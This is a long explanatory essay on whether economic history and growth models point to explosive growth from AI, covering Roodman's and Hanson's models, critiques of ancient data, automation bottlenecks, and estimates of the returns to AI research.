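Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, and output is arguably the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolas to both in 2001 and arrived at a blow-up date of about 2052. Such fits draw a smooth curve through the points and treat the distances from the curve as errors. But if growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows later growth, and these fits leave out that effect.

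David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the shocks into the equation. In his model the growth rate of output *Y* at each moment is

*sY*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + a random shock

where *s* sets the strength of reinvestment, δ allows for depreciation, and *B* plays the part of ε. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (four million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the first term by 46%. Starting from 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never blows up is about 10<sup>−69</sup>. That tiny number assumes the equation is right, so it can't be evidence that it is.

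Shocks greatly affect when the takeoff happens. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, plots twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. One blows up before 3000 BCE, and some still have not by 5000 CE. Roodman calculates from the fitted model that the median blow-up date from this starting point is 1527 CE.

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The model was fitted to this same history, so Roodman ran a harder test. For each date, he refitted the model using only earlier figures and checked where the actual figure fell in the predicted range. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four most recent figures, from 1990 onward, all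 fell at low percentiles. So growth in the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, even when the model was fitted to data that included its first decades, and recent growth has been slower than predicted. Roodman reports both failures and takes the first as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

The recent shortfall matters more for the forecast. With ε = 0.55, the formula 1/(ε*g*) puts the blow-up 28 years away only if output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate the same formula gives a date near 2069, though the random shocks make this arithmetic approximate. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median blow-up date was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

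Other choices also change the median date. When he used a series starting a million years ago, the median was 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used figures for every tenth year or every year after 1950. With population in place of output, it was 2175. With output per person, the model broke down, since the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE. The choice of series can therefore affect the forecast more than the uncertainty shown by the error bars.

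The equation must already have failed by most of these dates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, offers a more usable forecast from the model, which gives a 50% probability that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman takes the curve seriously because ordinary growth theory can produce it. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input, doubling them all. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds four units to each input. This triples them all, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth can accelerate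 like this even when ideas are getting harder to find, because a richer world can spend more looking for them.

Textbook models avoid the acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman finds this assumption harder to justify than the acceleration, because American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820 and he sees no simple theory that explains such steadiness. His colleague replies that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is no surprise if research has diminishing returns, because an economy then needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing at a constant rate. Roodman had noted a problem with explanations based on population, since American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth held steady. Alexander suggests that a rising share of people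 working in research may have made up the difference. If so, income growth was steady partly because two trends happened to offset each other, and it may not stay steady.

When Roodman added a natural resource that renews slowly and that production uses up, simulated output shot upward and then collapsed to zero. He thinks the infinity in the simpler model shows that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than the last two centuries suggest. Johansen and Sornette similarly interpret the infinity in their model as a sign of an approaching change of regime.

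### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

Robin Hanson models growth as a sequence of separate eras of steady growth, or modes, rather than as Roodman's single accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three modes to world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. In the version of the model that adds exponentials together, every mode exists from the beginning, but the faster ones start so small that they take a very long time to noticeably affect total output. The growth rate jumps when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate.

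Output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode arrives with a similar speed-up, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson's doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is much shorter than the 19 years that world output took to double before 2019, probably in part because he used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who added a fourfold rise after 1800 to allow for new and better goods. Starting from 19 years, the same ratios give a doubling time of four to seven weeks. Both estimates rest on just two past transitions, and Hanson himself thought the data only weakly suggested a new mode.

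If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should be rising now, and each decade in which it doesn't rise is evidence against the model. On Hanson's model, the rate should stay roughly constant until the next mode takes over, perhaps with little warning. Growth since 1960 fits Hanson's model better. But his model has more adjustable numbers, because each mode needs its own growth rate and starting size, and it doesn't explain why there should be a next mode. The two models also differ less in the long run. If new modes kept arriving, each a hundred times faster than the last, the time between them would presumably shrink too, and Roodman points out that such a sequence would end in a singularity.

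They also disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Hanson treats it as a change of growth mode. Alexander, following Christiano, thinks total output may have stayed on its old hyperbola, and that the revolution only changed the result of growth from more people to higher incomes. He admits that this depends on "eyeballing a lot of graphs" after odd transformations. Roodman's graph is also hard to judge by eye. On logarithmic axes that count the years left until 2047, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations, but a small deviation on such axes can be a doubling of the world economy. His test on the 1820, 1870 and 1913 figures is more informative. All three results were above the 90th percentile, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries if they were independent.

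### How much of the early record is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that the early figures are largely guesswork and that the hyperbola's good fit depends on the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, growth appears to have accelerated steadily for ten thousand years only because a few centuries of good data were joined to a long series of guesses.

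Estimates of ancient population are very uncertain. Most researchers take them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who said they hadn't just "pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different compilers rarely disagree by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they have largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers. A database built for climate modelling gives an uncertainty of 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

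Figures for earlier periods are worse. Kremer and Roodman both use numbers that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, including 125,000 people a million years ago. Hanson dismissed these as old speculation and preferred a later estimate of half a million people for the period between 500,000 and a million years ago. Roodman checked that estimate and found that multiplying the area and population density behind it gives 9.65 million. He wrote to its author, who readily supposed that the paper contained an error.

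Before 1500, output figures add little information beyond the population figures. Since most people lived near subsistence, researchers calculate output by multiplying population by an income per person of between about $400 and $570. Where Maddison gives no income figure, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows it falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. De Long projects a modern relation between income and population growth back into the past and gets a substantial rise in income between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a small fall.

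Roodman had tested some of this before Garfinkel's essay appeared. He gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. When he also lowered all the early figures together, by almost two-thirds for the most ancient, the median blow-up date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by a similar factor moved it to 2043. These tests show that the date doesn't depend much on the general level of the early figures. They are a weaker answer to the objection that the early figures are guesswork, because multiplying every figure by a smoothly changing factor leaves the bumps and plateaus where the compilers put them.

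Roodman's results on the Industrial Revolution mostly favour Garfinkel. When he fitted the model to successively longer stretches of history, the calculation often failed to converge until the data reached about 1500. There were too few data points before then, and his preferred series has only 36 in total. Separate fits for regions that had little contact before 1500 would be a good independent test, but the Americas have only seven population estimates for the whole period. The ancient data are compatible with a hyperbola but are only weak evidence for one.

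There are two better replies. First, the case for acceleration doesn't rest only on the curve. Kremer's mechanism is plausible, and the evidence from separated regions supports it without requiring a world total for 5000 BCE. Second, rejecting the hyperbola doesn't imply that future growth will be steady. If the Industrial Revolution was a break that earlier growth did not foreshadow, then growth rates can jump by a large factor for reasons that no trend line captures, which is close to Hanson's position. Garfinkel's objection removes the blow-up date and the argument that acceleration is normal, but it doesn't rule out another jump.

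### From more people to more AI

Neither Roodman's data nor Hanson's include any AI. The argument that history points to an AI-driven singularity depends on AI restoring a link that falling fertility broke, in which more output led to more people and so to more inventors. Machines have replaced a great deal of human labour since 1800, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things", so a richer world got more tractors without getting more inventors. With AI, money could buy computers to run AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output, which would buy more computers. Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has come back in this form, as a hypothesis about software.

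For the old loop to start again, AI systems have to act as additional researchers, so that doubling the spending roughly doubles the research effort. A tool that makes every human researcher 30% more productive isn't enough, because it speeds up research once and leaves the supply of researchers fixed. The ideas must also raise output in general, or at least the output that pays for the computers. The historical fits can't settle how far automation has to go before that happens, which is a question for economic models of automated labour.

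History supports the conditional claim that when extra output produced extra innovators, growth tended to accelerate. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* argues that this is useful against the objection that accelerating growth would be unprecedented. It also advises against using the model to date the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), because the model leaves out nearly everything relevant to that question. This advice seems right, since Roodman's 2047 comes from extending a process in which extra output produced extra innovators mainly through births, as if that process had never been interrupted. If AI systems become able to replace researchers in 2030 or 2080, the acceleration would start then, whatever date the old curve implies.

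Using the historical exponent to forecast growth from AI is no safer than using the date. The exponent describes growth among farmers and artisans over thousands of years, when each new inventor took about two decades to raise. A company can copy a trained AI system as fast as it can get the computers to run it, so the feedback loop could run much faster than it did with people. The loop could also be weaker if the ideas that AI systems look for get harder to find more quickly than improvements in farming did.

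## When automation could make economic growth explode

Whether AI can restart the old loop between output and invention depends on how much of the work machines can do. Economists study this with production functions, equations that relate an economy's output to its inputs. In the simplest ones, growth stays ordinary as long as people still do a large part of the work, and it explodes once machines do everything. Most of the disagreement is about what happens when machines can do most tasks but not all.

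### From diminishing returns to machines that build machines

The standard textbook production function is

*Y* = *AK*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software) and *L* is labour. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. In competitive markets it also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put that share at 42% for American private business in 2023, so 0.4 is a reasonable value.

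Suppose technology and the workforce stay fixed while people keep investing. Doubling the capital raises output by 32%, and doubling it again adds another 32% but costs twice as much. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy invests 20% of its output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear. At those rates, capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because investment then only replaces what wears out. Capital is now worth about two and a half years of output, so output would rise by about 37% and then stay flat.

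Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building and repairing other machines, at lower cost. A machine that costs more than a worker doesn't count as automation in these models, because no firm would use it. Extra capital no longer needs extra workers, so output is proportional to capital, *Y* = *BK*. If the economy saves a share *s* of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, the growth rate is *sB* − δ.

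A dollar of capital, combined with labor, now yields about 40 cents of output a year. If machines alone yielded as much, the economy still saved 20% of output, and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Growth would never slow down, but 3% is not an explosion. To reach 30% a year, either saving must rise to almost 88% of output, or machines must become cheap enough to produce output worth their cost in about seven months. If machines last about five years instead of twenty, that time must fall to under five months.

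Savings must also fund the investment in automation, and if automation lowers wages, it can reduce how much workers save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can finance itself. Their model includes "artificial labour", meaning AI systems that do people's work but that someone can own and buy more of, like other capital. Breakaway happens when saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers the investment that further automation needs. For example, if the owners save 30% of their income and further automation needs investment equal to 20% of output each year, breakaway requires two-thirds of all income to go to the owners. Until then, automation depends partly on workers' savings.

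Surprisingly, they find that a further step of automation can make breakaway more secure even if it lowers output, because it shifts income toward the owners, whose saving pays for the next step. But an economy could finance all its own automation and still grow at 3% a year, so breakaway does not imply explosive growth.

Growth accelerates only if machines keep getting better or cheaper, which requires new ideas. If ideas arrive at a steady pace whatever the economy does, *B* grows exponentially and the growth rate rises with it. Output then follows something like a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If output also funds research, and machines do that research, faster growth brings ideas sooner, and those ideas speed up growth again. The growth rate then rises at a speed roughly proportional to its own square, so output follows a hyperbola and has a blow-up date. In their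 survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call these two outcomes Type I and Type II growth explosions, following Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The survey also covers much less dramatic outcomes, including a permanent fall in the growth rate.

To find how much work machines must take over before growth feeds on itself, suppose output rises by 1%. Saving eventually raises capital by 1% too, which adds α% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually raises technology by *r*%, where *r* = λ/β is the returns parameter from earlier. If α + *r* is above 1, the extra 1% of output leads to more than 1% of further output, and growth accelerates even with a constant population. If the sum is below 1, each round of extra output is smaller than the last and the process fades out.

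Jones and Tonetti take values from earlier research that make *r* equal to one-third. With α at 0.4, α + *r* is 0.73, so today's economy can't accelerate by itself. If machines did enough of the work to raise α above two-thirds, the sum would pass 1. Under full automation α is 1, so any positive *r* is enough, even if ideas quickly get harder to find, though that would delay the explosion.

The case for explosive growth therefore depends on machines that can do every essential task, including research, more cheaply than people. It also depends on enough saving to build machines faster than they wear out, and on ideas that keep improving them. Jones and Tonetti list several works that raise the possibility of an explosion under such conditions, including Davidson's 2021 report, a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, and 2025 work from the research institute Epoch AI. Aghion and colleagues also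 find that an explosion is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but they stress that bottlenecks may prevent it. Because factories take time to build, the earlier argument about delays rules out infinite output here too, but not growth far above 30% a year.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

The textbook function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The assumption is strong because it means that enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

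Consider an economy with many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 among them. The formula for output is then particularly simple:

1/*Y* = the average of 1/*y* over all tasks

where *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. The average speed of a car journey follows the same rule. If you could drive half of the distance at infinite speed, the other half would still take as long as before, so your average speed would only double.

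When every task is at 1, output is also 1. If machines make half of the tasks unlimited, 1/*y* falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/*y* across all tasks falls to ½, and output doubles. Output rises tenfold if machines do this for 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold if they do it for 99%. It becomes unlimited only when machines do this for every task.

For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula

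gain in output = [1/(1 − *s*)]<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and *s* is now the share of total cost that goes to the tasks before machines make them free. Applying it to different values shows how much depends on σ:

| Tasks that become free, as a share of cost | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
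| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at most unless σ is well above 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, makes up a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth.

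*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains the weak-links argument for general readers. In Jones's version of this example, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, according to a summary of the published essay, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, the same automation would double GDP, so two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do could still predict gains that differ fivefold.

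The gains in the table are calculated as if the remaining tasks get no extra workers. But if machines take over half of the tasks, the people who did them can move to the other half. If people were spread evenly across tasks and are equally good at all of them, each remaining task then has twice as many workers. With a σ of 0.5, output rises fourfold instead of twofold, and automating 90% of tasks raises it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The actual gain depends on how many people the automated tasks employed and whether they can do the remaining work. For example, automating software development would free few people who know how to rewire a house.

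The best evidence for an elasticity below 1 comes from computers. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on them as prices fell. Conversable Economist reports that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of income in the American economy has been only about 3 to 4.5% since 1985, according to a chart by Jones. Jones and Tonetti also cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour.

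This is good evidence about the computers firms have bought so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system might take over the work of the person using it, which a spreadsheet can't do. The formula also assumes that σ is the same at every price. Economists measure σ from ordinary price changes, but the examples apply it to a price of zero.

### A slow explosion

To turn the bottleneck argument into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 150 essential tasks in a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one during the past century. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because work becomes cheap once rapidly improving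 machines do it, and income goes to whoever does the work that is still scarce.

In Jones and Tonetti's framework, moving a task from a worker to a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches just when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks faster than people improve at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950.

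These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers, which Jones and Tonetti, in their January draft, called "the key 'weak link'" in their work. In the March draft, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, with σ set to 0.3. In the first case, the historical pattern of American private business continues, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by about 1.7% a year at first, a pace that would halve it in about 41 years. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, and the human share shrinks by 4% a year at first, which would halve it in 17 years.

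If the historical pattern continues, growth speeds up so slowly that average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. For about 75 years, growth looks the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep those tasks it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

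Growth is much faster in the computer-sector case, starting at 4.2% a year in 2020, passing 6% by 2030 and approaching 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual growth made no lasting jump to 4.2% in 2020, so if such a break started now, these dates would be at least six years later. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links like the ones in this model.

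Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which combines the returns to research, the effect of ideas on machines and the capital share. Φ corresponds to 1 + ε in the earlier growth equation, so growth explodes when Φ is above 1. They calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the historical case and 2.06 for the computer-sector case. With a Φ of 2.06 and growth of 4.2%, the formula 1/(ε*g*) gives an explosion in 23 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, because machines need that long to take over the last human tasks.

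The value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle whether growth would explode. With population rising by 1% a year, it implies that growth would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. The eventual rate would be 9% with a Φ of 0.90 and 49% with a Φ of 0.98, and at 1 there is no finite rate. If the long-run capital share were 40% instead of 36% and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 1.08 and growth would explode. The calibration in the January draft put the economy above the threshold, and two months of revisions moved it below.

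The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. Income in 2060 was 19% above the constant-growth path in the January draft, 13% above in the March draft, and 15% above in Jones's slides from May. So if the historical pattern continues, the model's forecasts for the next forty years are fairly stable, but its prediction about whether growth ever explodes is hardly stable at all. The computer-sector case is less stable even in the near term. Its forecast for growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in May, and its forecast for income in 2050 rose from about 7 times the old trend to more than 23 times.

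Jones still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, a comparison he makes in his slides. He also takes seriously a pessimistic scenario in which AI only keeps growth from falling. Perhaps electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers each did just enough to maintain the steady growth of American income per person, and AI will do the same. Jones thinks weak links may also cause AI's dangers to arrive before its large benefits. Those benefits have to wait until machines can do nearly everything, but someone can do great harm by breaking a single link, for instance by using an AI system that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system.

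### Data in place of ideas

Data, like research, could keep extending automation to new tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), each task produces data as a by-product, as when a self-driving car records the roads it drives on, and machines trained on the data get better at the task. The data doesn't wear out, and it can also improve machines at other tasks.

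With a fixed amount of capital, automation in this model may start quickly, but it always ends slowly. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if it fell in proportion to 1/*t* and reached 10% after ten years, it would reach 1% only after a hundred years. People would keep the last tasks, even those machines could do, because employing people costs less than using scarce computing power on work that machines do inefficiently.

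A low elasticity of substitution (σ) helps automation reach every task in this model, although it slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's. When tasks are strong complements, the economy needs even those that machines do badly, so some capital goes to tasks with little data, and those tasks then produce the data they lacked. If tasks are easy to substitute, capital can concentrate in those that already have plenty of data, and people may keep the rest forever. The dividing line is σ = 1/η, where η measures how strongly extra data improves machines. If data can spread from any task to any other through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over every task for any value of σ.

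When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy also save and build more capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens even if tasks are strong complements, extra data soon adds little and capital wears out quickly. Unlike an earlier result by the economist William Nordhaus, this one doesn't require capital and labour to be good substitutes. Wages rise at first and then level off, because workers produce the data that trains their replacements. The theorem describes where such an economy ends up, and the finite date could still be very distant.

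### Robots, land and law

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post accepts the model but disputes when general-purpose robots will arrive. If robots did the remaining fifth of tasks within a decade, the slow growth paths in the simulations would not apply.

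The evidence for that date is thin. Bayesian Investor takes a trend that the research organisation METR measured mainly on software tasks, extends it to physical work, and adds two papers on robot dexterity. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. That is only one case, and today's robots learn much more generally than those cars did, but it shows how long the last few percent of a physical task can take to automate.

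Robots would not remove every weak link either. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after human labour no longer does. Machines can build power stations, so an automated economy can add to its energy supply, although slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists power and capital among the possible limits on computing, which matters for AI research that speeds up AI research as well as for the wider economy.

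Land is a harder limit, since machines can't build more of it. Suppose landowners get 5% of all income and machines do all the work. If the elasticity between land and everything else is 1, α is 0.95, and growth still explodes as long as *r* is above 0.05. If the elasticity is below 1, landowners' share of income grows as other inputs become plentiful. Output then can't rise above a ceiling unless ideas keep making each hectare more productive, as they have in farming. The height of the ceiling matters more than its existence, since a ceiling at 200 times today's output would leave room for about twenty years of growth at 30% a year.

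Another reply is that the economy might change what it makes. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and a new technology is a new way of doing an existing task. (They also tried a version with new goods, which gave many of the same predictions.) But robots that mine ore, smelt it and assemble more robots don't need kindergarten teachers, so that part of the economy could grow explosively by itself. Much of this growth might not appear in GDP, because statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If robots became nearly free and buyers still wanted teachers and nurses, most spending would go to teachers and nurses. The relevant elasticity of substitution would then be the one between the things people want to buy.

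Governments can also create weak links. A rule that a person must approve every medicine or fly every aircraft keeps people doing that task even if a machine could do it better, and Cunningham and colleagues think politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially. In Jones and Tonetti's model, reserving 3% of essential tasks for people is enough to prevent an explosion permanently. Nearly all income also eventually goes to labour, because everything else becomes so cheap. As those few human tasks grew more expensive, firms would have more reason to lobby against the rules or move to a country without them.

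## AI research that speeds up AI research

The weak links in the wider economy would matter less if AI only had to take over AI research. AI research is a small part of the economy and mostly happens on computers, so machines might do all of it while people still rewire buildings and run kindergartens. AI progress could then accelerate long before GDP growth did. Whether this happens depends on how fast research effort grows compared with how fast new ideas get harder to find.

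### Good's missing premise

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion because it would surpass people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities. His argument also depends on a premise he did not state, that each machine improves on its designer by enough to keep the improvements from dying away.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the percentage gains never shrink. If each round also takes the same time, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage gains get larger or the rounds get shorter.

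Chalmers thought a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to a next gain of much more than 10%. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers considered Turing's design ability only slightly above average.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement, when researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average.

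Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the improvements to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

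Bottlenecks are another reason, since the slowest parts of an algorithm limit its speed just as weak links limit an economy's output. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. At least for chess, whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

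Thorstad shows that the third premise needs evidence, but doesn't show that it is false. A reader's comment under *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, points out that progress can accelerate even if every improvement is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that several models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. The dispute is therefore about the relative size of these two effects, which can be expressed as a single number, the returns parameter *r*.

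### What *r* measures

The usual derivation is in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from

d*A*/d*t* = *E*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. With effort fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>−β</sup>, so each doubling of *A* divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. This is Thorstad's fished-out pond. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>.

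Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on those computers, or the same number of researchers who are each worth twice as much. Either way, effort is proportional to *A*, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

with *c* = *k*<sup>λ</sup>. Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup> through extra effort and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup> because the remaining ideas are harder. The result is the earlier growth equation with ε = λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that *r* = λ/β is above 1.

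Researchers estimate *r* from historical periods of steady growth. The growth rate of *A*, *E*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>, stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of *A*. In such a period, the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of effort gives *r*, the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of effort.

Computer chips are a good example. According to Thorstad, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so maintaining that pace must have taken about eighteen times as much effort. About four doublings of effort therefore produced about 21 doublings of transistors, which makes *r* about 5. Thorstad uses chips as evidence against a singularity, but *r* was far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find.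 This value overstates what extra researchers alone could achieve. As Chan and colleagues note, studies of this kind count all research spending as effort, including spending on equipment, and *r* is lower when only labour increases.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model assumes no diminishing returns. Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence grows by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Effort rises in proportion to machine intelligence, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so no finite value of *r* describes the model. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad's evidence on research productivity counts heavily against a β of zero, but it doesn't establish whether β is larger than λ.

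Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, so two fields with the same ratio can accelerate at different speeds.

### The estimates and why they are weak

Several groups have estimated *r* for software by comparing how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated *r* for computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*,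 also published by Forethought that year. The most widely used estimates, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), cover three subfields of AI.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
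| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The ranges for Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 90% intervals. Li and colleagues built an illustrative probability distribution from the first of these intervals, 0.727 to 2.094, which gives a 74% chance that *r* exceeds 1. They stress that the calculation doesn't validate the interval.

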